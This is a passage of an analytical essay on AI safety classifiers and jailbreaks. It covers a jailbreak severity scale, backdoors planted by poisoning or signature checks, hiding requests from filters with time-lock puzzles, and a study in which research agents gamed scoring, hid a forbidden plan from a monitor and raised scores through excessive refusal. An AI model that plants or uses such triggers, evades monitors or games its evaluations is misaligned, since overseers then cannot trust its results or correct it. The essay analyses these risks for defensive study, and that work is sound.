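The repair took at most 18 days, including the review with the government. That is within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow, although their hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours. Fable 5 was offline during the repair, so the episode doesn't show how much harm a serious jailbreak would do while a model stayed in use.

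### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic's proposed remedy for the disagreement was a common way to grade jailbreaks, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The early July draft covers only cyber jailbreaks and scores each one on four axes:

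| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Gives expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

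The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the level if the total understates the danger, for instance when the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however broad or easy it is.

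If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the Amazon finding would have a capability gain of zero and would rate CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the scale favours its side, but that doesn't make the rule wrong. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little additional harm, and withdrawing the model would take a tool from defenders without taking one from attackers.

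The rule works less well across a whole industry. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, and people have jailbroken all of them to do the same dangerous task. Each jailbreak scores zero when graded separately, because the other four models can already do the task. The companies could prevent the harm only if all five fixed their models. The scale also lowers the rating of one company's jailbreak when a competitor releases a similarly capable model with poor safeguards, and FAR.AI's tests show that safeguards differ enormously.

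A method scores low on discoverability when a researcher reports it in confidence, and high once somebody posts it online. This is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to consider how the method would score if it were made public, since the developer can't control who finds it next.

The scale also leaves out two quantities that the safety case includes: the number of likely attackers and the harm a successful attack would cause. The scale can help a company decide which report to handle first, but it can't show whether the total risk from a model is acceptable, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it can.

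### What has happened to the scale and the classifiers since

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body Anthropic co-founded, has a draft rating for cyber jailbreaks that also grades breadth. The draft may come from the same effort, since Google and Microsoft belong to both groups. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It says it will start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

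Fable's classifiers have become more permissive. After the biology update in August, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with new cyber safeguards that intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding product. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but it still passes requests for exploit writing, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs to weaker models.

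The Amazon researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. The September rules would permit that, and only the exploit demonstration might still count as a bypass. Whether an output is a jailbreak depends on what the developer forbids, so the number of jailbreaks can fall because the policy changed, even if the classifier hasn't improved.

Anthropic also relaxed the 30-day retention rule that it had defended in June. Eligible business customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new system is ready. Under that system, customers will store the records on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. These customers are probably much less likely than anonymous users to be planning an attack, but until the new system is ready, Anthropic will have less evidence to investigate if somebody misuses one of their accounts.

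Anthropic has also changed how it words the test result. In June, it reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, it reports no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" after its own tests, work by two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan. If "critical" means the top level of the draft scale, the statement would be true even if testers had found a jailbreak one level down, rated high.

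## What inspecting a classifier could show that testing cannot

The strongest case for inspection is that it could reveal a hidden trigger, or backdoor. Someone who tampers with a classifier's training data could make it rate any message containing a secret phrase as harmless, while it works normally on all other messages. If the phrase is four words picked at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities. Participants sent 198,000 queries to Anthropic's final system in 2026. If every query had tried a different phrase, the chance of hitting the right one would have been about one in 50 billion.

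The bounty's result would still be accurate for people who don't know the phrase, but it wouldn't show what the person who planted the phrase, or anyone they told, could do.

### How little tampered data it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team, which included staff of UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

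At every model size, 250 documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the attack. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text.

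The team also poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to how developers make a safety classifier. They trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely affected the attack. The model still refused harmful requests containing a phrase that resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would have seen nothing unusual.

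These were ordinary language models, but the same attack applies to classifiers. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes backdoors that make a model label harmful prompts as safe when it is used as a safety classifier.

An outsider could probably tamper with web text more easily than with a Constitutional Classifier's fine-tuning data, since another model writes most of that data. But a trigger planted in web text would have to survive the later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the pretraining text planted a backdoor that survived all of an AI agent's later training. In a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. An attacker who wants a complicated behaviour to last may therefore need far more than 250 documents.

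Adding clean data isn't a reliable defence either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a small image classifier that learned a backdoor for certain digits only after the researchers mixed clean examples into the poisoned ones. When it was trained on the poisoned data alone, it misclassified only 9.8% of those digits when they carried the trigger.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Testing provably cannot detect some backdoors, and inspection cannot detect a few of them either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a dishonest contractor to train a classifier for loan applications. The contractor wants to sell applicants a way to get approved.

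In one of their constructions, the contractor makes the classifier check for a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The classifier reverses its decision when tiny changes to an application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, form a valid signature. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing other people's altered applications wouldn't help the bank make a new one.

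That proof covers a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. If the bank could examine the classifier's parameters, it might find the signature check, which no bounty would uncover.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction removes this advantage, but only for two simple kinds of machine learning, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The contractor runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Even if the bank examines the classifier, the data and the random numbers, it can't detect the tampering unless it can solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. They leave open whether the same is possible for other training methods, which would include those used for today's safety classifiers.

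Backdoors that come only from poisoned data are probably easier to detect. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a defender with full access to the model and enough examples can reconstruct the rule behind such a backdoor. If the model learned which messages count as triggers by training on labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. But the defender needs messages already known to contain the trigger, and a developer who has never seen the trigger has none, so the result is mainly useful after an incident.

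| How the backdoor got in | Testing without the trigger | Inspecting the finished classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Very unlikely to find it | May find it, and can reconstruct the rule from enough known triggers |
| Added signature check | Infeasible, by proof | May find it |
| Tampered random numbers, in two simple kinds of model | Infeasible, by proof | Infeasible, by proof |

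Controlling how a classifier is trained may therefore protect a developer better than inspecting the finished classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or that the contractor could prove it ran the training as agreed. A company that trains its own classifier already controls the random numbers, so it has more reason to worry about the web text used to train the underlying model, any data it gets from outside, and its own staff.

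### What readable features have revealed

A classifier can also pick up a trigger by accident, if an irrelevant detail happens to coincide with the label "harmless" in its training data. Inspection has a better record with these accidental triggers.

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting questions about biological weapons. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it. The team trained a classifier on these features and examined the features that influenced it most.

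One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting. It was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in several synthetic datasets, and most of its activity came from harmless ones. When the team added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, the classifier scored almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. An ordinary classifier trained on the raw activations failed in the same way. When the team looked for weaknesses using the raw activations instead of the features, the phrases they found were much less effective.

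Inspection therefore led the team to a weakness that testers would have had to guess. The feature-based classifier also did better than the one using raw activations on text the researchers had translated or encoded, scoring 0.96 against 0.90 (1 is perfect). Later work has built on the idea, including *NExT-Guard* (2026), which uses such features to screen answers as the model writes them.

But the features don't cover everything. Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the activations that the features fail to explain, and it performed about as well as the others. They suspect that the residual contains faint copies of the features. It holds enough information to sort harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a trigger could operate there without appearing in the list of features.

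#### Explanations that turn out to be wrong

A readable feature can also suggest an explanation that doesn't hold up. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to detect attacks using 18 datasets. A probe on a Llama model scored 0.997 on new examples from datasets used in training, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training.

Fomin examined the 50 most influential features in a feature-based version and found that 14 of them (28%) were shortcuts, which were useful only because of particular datasets. For a second model, the share was 44%. Removing all 14 shortcuts from the first model changed the score by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the drop in performance. The share of features counted as shortcuts also depends on the cutoff, and other reasonable cutoffs give anything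 from 14% to 56%.

#### A flaw that was visible in the training data

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the training data. In one widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". A classifier trained on this data could learn to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is harmless, even when the rest of the response is dangerous.

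To check, the researchers added refusal phrases to harmful answers and changed nothing else. For 37.7% of the answers, at least one of three phrases made WildGuard, a classifier trained on that dataset, switch its verdict to harmless. Unrelated sentences changed the verdict for only 0.7%. Llama Guard 3 had the same weakness, but Meta hasn't disclosed its training data.

The team then found and suppressed a small set of internal components involved in the mistake. Across seven classifiers, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the classifiers that also label refusals still recognised real refusals about as well as before. The fix also worked when the phrase appeared in parts of the answer that the team hadn't used to find the components. This is probably the best recent example of inspection improving a safety classifier, though about a fifth of the failures remained.

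Anthropic's training process might create a similar imbalance. Sharma and colleagues remove refusals from their harmful examples, for good reason, but this could leave refusal wording mostly in the harmless ones. Outsiders can't check because the data is private.

Some classifiers write a rationale before giving a verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) traced both steps and found that partly different internal components produce them, so a sensible rationale does not guarantee that the verdict follows from it. The paper leaves open whether these components explain all of a classifier's behaviour.

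Testing can also reveal what a classifier responds to, with no need to look inside it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) fed prompts to several classifiers a tenth at a time and found that their scores often jumped as soon as a short, unsafe-looking fragment appeared.

### Whether a linear probe counts as understanding

A linear probe reads the guarded model's activations, but using one doesn't amount to inspection, because developers fit its weights to labelled examples and judge it by how many attacks it catches, as they do with any other classifier. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer of the model because that let the fewest attacks through, about 1.4% of a fixed set, and they didn't first work out how the model represents harm.

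The probe's weights show which combination of activations separated harmful training examples from harmless ones. That combination might track harm, the subject, or the style of writing. The probe flagged more harmless science questions than a separate classifier did, which suggests that it partly tracks the subject.

A probe that accurately reads a model's own judgement will still be wrong when the model misjudges a request. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found that a linear readout predicted a model's own verdict better than it predicted the correct answer.

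One reasonable standard for understanding a classifier is being able to predict a failure before seeing it. Bricken and colleagues met this standard by predicting which kind of text would fool their classifier, but nothing published about Anthropic's probe meets it.

The probe may still help against a hidden trigger because it reads a different model, so a trigger planted only in the separate classifier would not affect it. But Anthropic averages the two scores, so a poisoned classifier could outweigh the probe. Suppose the probe gives a harmful exchange a logit of 3 (a probability of 0.95) and the poisoned classifier gives it −6. With Anthropic's weights, the combined logit is 1.65 − 2.70 = −1.05, a probability of 0.26, and the exchange might get through. Blocking whenever either component is very confident that an exchange is harmful would prevent this but cause more false alarms.

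### Certificates for a defined set of changes

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's verdict will stay the same for any change to an input that falls within a defined set. Within that set, it is much stronger than testing because it covers changes nobody has tried.

A simple method is to delete tokens from the end of a prompt and check what remains. Suppose a classifier blocks a certain harmful prompt, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end to get past it. The developer can run the classifier on the full prompt and on 20 shorter versions, with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on, and block the request if any version is flagged. One of the shorter versions must be the original prompt, which the classifier blocks, so the attack fails whatever tokens the attacker added.

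This would defeat a hidden trigger at the end of a prompt without anyone having to find it. But the number of checks rises quickly as the set of changes grows. For a prompt of 100 tokens, including the attacker's additions:

| Changes the certificate covers | Extra checks |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens added at the end | 20 |
| One unbroken phrase of up to 20 tokens, added anywhere | 1,810 |
| Up to three separate tokens, added anywhere | 166,750 |
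| Rewording, translation or a change of style | Deletion gives no guarantee |

There are about 10²⁰ ways to insert three tokens into a short prompt, so the third certificate rules out far more attacks than a bounty could try. But that set is tiny compared with the range of attacks people use. In Anthropic's first programme, most successful participants reworded the question or asked for very long answers, and no certificate in the table covers either method. Kaneko points out that triggers can also be grammatical patterns or writing styles, which deleting a few tokens doesn't remove.

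Long prompts make the method impractical. Claude.ai inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens in one sample, and covering two inserted tokens at that length would take about 186 million checks. Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. The certificate applies only to prompts that the classifier would block in their original form, so it doesn't help with harmful requests that the classifier would have missed anyway.

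A related defence adds random noise to the input to try to disrupt whatever the attacker changed. Goldwasser and colleagues found that to stop backdoors this way, the defender must know how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. Adding enough noise to stop those might make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

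Undetectable backdoors also mean that nobody can rely on examining a finished classifier to certify that it is robust. If someone found an undetectable backdoor for a training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers, there would be a second classifier that no efficient check could tell from a robust one, even though a small change to any input would reverse its verdict. The deletion method avoids this problem because it changes how the system uses the classifier and repeats the checks for every message.

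### Limits on what any filter can catch

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 at each step. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Whoever made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. They multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divide 2¹⁰ by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. With a large enough number in place of 77, it is believed that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

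In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the result in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and follow it, but the filter doesn't have time to find the solution, and without it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The result depends on several assumptions:

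- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
- The filter can't see the model's parameters or internal workings when it judges a prompt.
- Innocent prompts vary a lot, and the filter has to let most of them through.
- Someone has built the model to look for hidden puzzles and obey what they contain.

The last assumption limits how far the theorem applies in practice. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but reply that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody used them. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, that took more than $60 million. The comparison is fair as a warning, but it doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT behaves like the model in the proof. A weaker version of the problem does occur in practice, since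 capable models can interpret disguised requests that a smaller classifier misses.

The theorem also covers only filters that judge the prompt. An output classifier provides a second check when the model answers, and it can read any answer that a novice can read. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem on output filters, which holds even for filters more powerful than the model. In that theorem, the harm in an answer is hidden behind a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve. This could describe a complicated plan whose bad consequences nobody can foresee, but it doesn't describe clear instructions for making a weapon well.

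Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters that have no access to the model's internals. If they are right, developers have a reason to use linear probes. A probe reads the activations after the model has begun to decode a disguised request, so one of the assumptions of their theorem doesn't apply to it. But no theorem shows that a probe will catch such requests, so the developer still has to test it.

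### Inspection tools need testing too

Defenders of bounties can point out that every successful inspection described here ended in a test. Bricken and colleagues confirmed their suspicion by attacking the classifier, and Feng and colleagues measured their repair by counting failures. Fomin's test overturned an explanation that had looked convincing. A claim about what a feature or component does is only a hypothesis until someone tests it.

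The same goes for tools that look for backdoors. Researchers can plant triggers in many models and count how many a tool finds, which is roughly how benchmarks like ToxScreen work. By the rule of three, a tool that finds all 60 planted triggers could still miss up to 5% of similar ones. It may miss many more unfamiliar ones.

This objection shows that inspection can't replace testing, but the two have different uses. A researcher can check an inspection tool on models where the right answer is known, then use it on one where it isn't. A bounty has no known answer to compare its results with unless the developer plants a weakness. Inspection can also help testers spend their limited time on a likely weakness.

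#### How far the comparison with ciphers holds

Ciphers seem to be the best precedent for trusting something because attacks on it have failed. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are secure. People trust AES, the most widely used one, largely because cryptographers have tried to break it for more than 25 years without finding a practical attack. One argument is that if banks can rely on AES for this reason, failed attacks should also be enough reason to trust safety classifiers.

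Cryptographers can study the whole design of a cipher. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. Anyone can therefore analyse AES at any time, without permission, and publish even a partial result. Bounty participants get limited access and can't publish freely. A failed attack on AES also adds to a public record of which approaches don't work, whereas outsiders learn nothing from most failed attacks on a classifier.

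A cipher is also simple enough for people to analyse each step. Cryptographers attack weakened versions to estimate the full version's safety margin. For some other cryptographic systems, they can prove that breaking the system would mean solving a well-known hard problem. The signature backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues has a proof of this kind. Nobody has such a proof for a safety classifier, so jailbreaking one isn't known to require solving a hard problem.

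The biggest difference between a classifier and a cipher such as AES is that a classifier has no key. Someone who knows all about AES still has to find one key among at least 2¹²⁸. A jailbreak needs only wording that the classifier misjudges, and many wordings may work. One participant found a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system in about 30 hours, and people would stop using AES if an attack on it were that fast.

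Trust in cryptography also has limits, because decades of failed attacks with ordinary computers don't show that a scheme would withstand a new kind of machine. Ball and colleagues note that quantum computers could break the older kinds of time-lock puzzle, including the one in their proof.

Developers could give classifiers some of the public scrutiny that ciphers get without publishing the ones they use. They could release small research classifiers trained by the same method and let anyone analyse them and publish the results. Weaknesses in a small version might well point to weaknesses in the real one. Feng and colleagues found that large and small classifiers from the same family shared the refusal shortcut, and that it was usually worse in the small ones. Attackers could study the research versions too, so the developer would need to fix any weaknesses people found before someone tried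 them on the real system.

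## Whether tested classifiers are a precedent for trusting AI-produced safety methods

Developers rely on safety classifiers because they perform well in tests, although nobody can fully explain the classifiers' decisions. AI systems have begun to devise safety methods, including alignment methods, which train a model to behave as its developers intend. If a hard enough test can justify using a classifier that nobody fully understands, perhaps it can also justify using an alignment method that an AI system devised.

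Few people seem to argue from classifiers in particular, but some make a similar case about automated research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates judging research from judging the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of its authors' reputation and the peer review. Similarly, people could train an AI researcher on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to estimate how well it will do on problems they can't check. Carlsmith thinks such behavioural evidence could be extremely powerful even if people can see little of what happens inside the AI, as long as the AI isn't scheming (secretly working towards aims of its own).

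The main motive for automating safety research is speed. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI systems are improving themselves.

Researchers at UK AISI are much more doubtful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of the AI systems is scheming.

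The analogy is fairly strong, because language models already write most of a Constitutional Classifier's training examples and grade most jailbreaks. People who trust the classifier therefore already trust something that models helped to build and test. An AI system that also devised the training method would take over one more step.

### An automated search for alignment methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

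For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, describe it in a short paper, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

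The score was based on how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is 34%, compared with 47% for an ordinary average. If it makes no progress on one of them, its score is zero.

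A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, read each method's code before training and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. They then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and a judge model rates the result.

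Anthropic, which supported the work through its fellows programme, reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the unseen benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also did better under Petri in almost every comparison.

The best AI-devised method also beat the best proposal from human researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. That comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

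The capability check was fairly lenient. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check used so few test questions that it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later version of the paper with a more cautious title, says the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't certify that it is unchanged.

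### Whether anyone had to understand the methods

A method could win on its scores without anyone understanding it, but the methods were understandable. The winning method for deception used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, and trained the model to go along with the true statement and correct the false one. Most proposals refined published techniques, and 98% of the sycophancy proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

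The agents had to write each short paper before training, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results. Another monitor checked that the paper matched the code. A paper can pass that check and still be wrong about why the method works, and nobody can tell what the trained model learned by reading its parameters. Classifiers have much the same limitation, since people can read a classifier's plain-language constitution but not its parameters.

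The study shows that people can find useful methods without understanding each one, provided they understand the tests. The researchers checked the tests by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark. The study doesn't test whether people should trust methods they can't understand.

| Task | Anthropic's classifiers | August 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Define failure | People write the constitution | People choose and check benchmarks |
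| Devise the training method | People | AI agents |
| Produce training examples | A helpful-only model | Templates, public datasets and the model being trained |
| Search for failures | Paid attackers and automated attacks | Benchmarks and an AI auditor |
| Judge the results | Mostly a language model | Fixed rules and language models |

### Defining the target

A chemical-weapons classifier has a fairly clear target. A chemist can usually tell whether an answer would help someone make a forbidden substance, although people may disagree about borderline questions.

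Alignment research varies more. Carlsmith distinguishes work that tries to improve a number, ordinary science that people can check against experiments, and conceptual work that they can check only by thinking about it. The August study belongs in the first group. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) classes benchmark design as conceptual work and notes that it is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. In the August study, people had already designed the benchmark.

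The original version of the study stated that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version drops this wording, which is an improvement because people build the benchmarks and can choose badly. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two related benchmarks it hadn't been optimised for, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%.

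Agents can also raise a safety score in ways nobody wants. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission scored more than twice as high as the best one that passed every check, but it refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the run's 73 rejections. Classifier developers have the same problem and measure the refusal rate to control it. Chen and colleagues caught these submissions because they had anticipated the problem, but developers can't add checks for side effects that nobody has thought of.

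### Seeing a failure

A successful jailbreak produces an answer that somebody can read, and a bounty pays people to report it, but a flawed alignment method may leave no such evidence. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much those reveal about the behaviour they care about.

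Bowkis and colleagues also expect the remaining errors in AI-produced research to be the ones people are worst at noticing, because training on human approval discourages only the mistakes that reviewers catch. They accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to spot, partly because the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning.

Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or very rare, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so a short conversation with an auditor wouldn't reveal them.

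As with layered classifiers, adding tests helps less if the tests share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. In the August study, Claude models devised the methods, approved the code, conducted and judged the audits, and looked for cheating, so their mistakes could easily be related.

### Repairing it in time

Anthropic repaired Fable 5's classifier within 18 days without having to retrain the model behind it. Some alignment failures are just as easy to repair. If a chatbot turns out to flatter its users, for example, the developer can retrain it and release a new version.

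The difficulty is greatest when the failure involves a model that could do serious damage. Carlsmith compares alignment with research on making AI more capable, where a team may lose a training run if its AI researcher cheats, but can then start again. If similar cheating puts a critical flaw in a safety case, the developer may not get a second try. A classifier's failure can also be irreversible if it helps someone carry out an attack, but the classifier won't resist being replaced.

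Errors could also accumulate if each generation of AI helps to assess the next, as in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a successor, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten generations would be about 40%.

### Recognising the test

A classifier can behave differently in a test than in use if someone has planted a hidden trigger or if the test inputs are unlike real traffic, but it has no known motive to look safer than it is.

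Passing a safety test is less convincing if the model could recognise the test and work out what the testers wanted to see. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent such a detailed story. The same story from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence.

In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model show more awareness of being tested. A judge model rated each conversation from 1 (no sign of awareness) to 10 (the model said it was being tested and explained how it knew). This check is useful, but a model that recognised the test and didn't say so would presumably score 1.

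One of these experiments is especially relevant to the precedent because Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to align a somewhat more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the result is measured by the same Petri score the agent was trying to raise, so it is weaker evidence than the small-model experiments, where the agents optimised benchmarks and Petri served as a separate test.

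The AI researchers sometimes tried to game the process. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score better by chance. In ten, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some attempts fell into more than one group). None of the reported methods came from these attempts. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

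### How far the precedent goes

The precedent works well for failures that people can define, observe and reverse. Suppose an AI agent invents a new way to train a chemical-weapons classifier. The developer could put the classifier through the usual bounty, measure its refusal rate and monitor it after release. If it did as well as a classifier designed by people, it would matter very little that an AI had invented the training method. Developers could come to trust a method for reducing sycophancy in an ordinary chatbot in a similar way, although sycophancy is harder to define.

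Developers could make the comparison fairer by paying people to attack models trained with AI-devised methods, instead of relying on an AI auditor. Bowkis and colleagues suggest something similar for research papers. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. Because the first team would know which errors were hidden, the exercise would show how many the second team missed.

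The precedent gives much less support for using tests alone to decide whether a very capable model has hidden aims, because classifier bounties have never tested for them. Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that people can check, then using it to develop better ways to detect scheming and evaluate the rest. This order is sensible, but the new detection methods would themselves need testing on models that might be trying to defeat them.

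Developers also trust classifiers less than the argument implies. They expect some attackers to get through, so they add monitoring, account bans and rapid repairs. An alignment method trusted to the same degree would be one safeguard among several, and its test results alone wouldn't justify giving a model the power to do irreversible harm.
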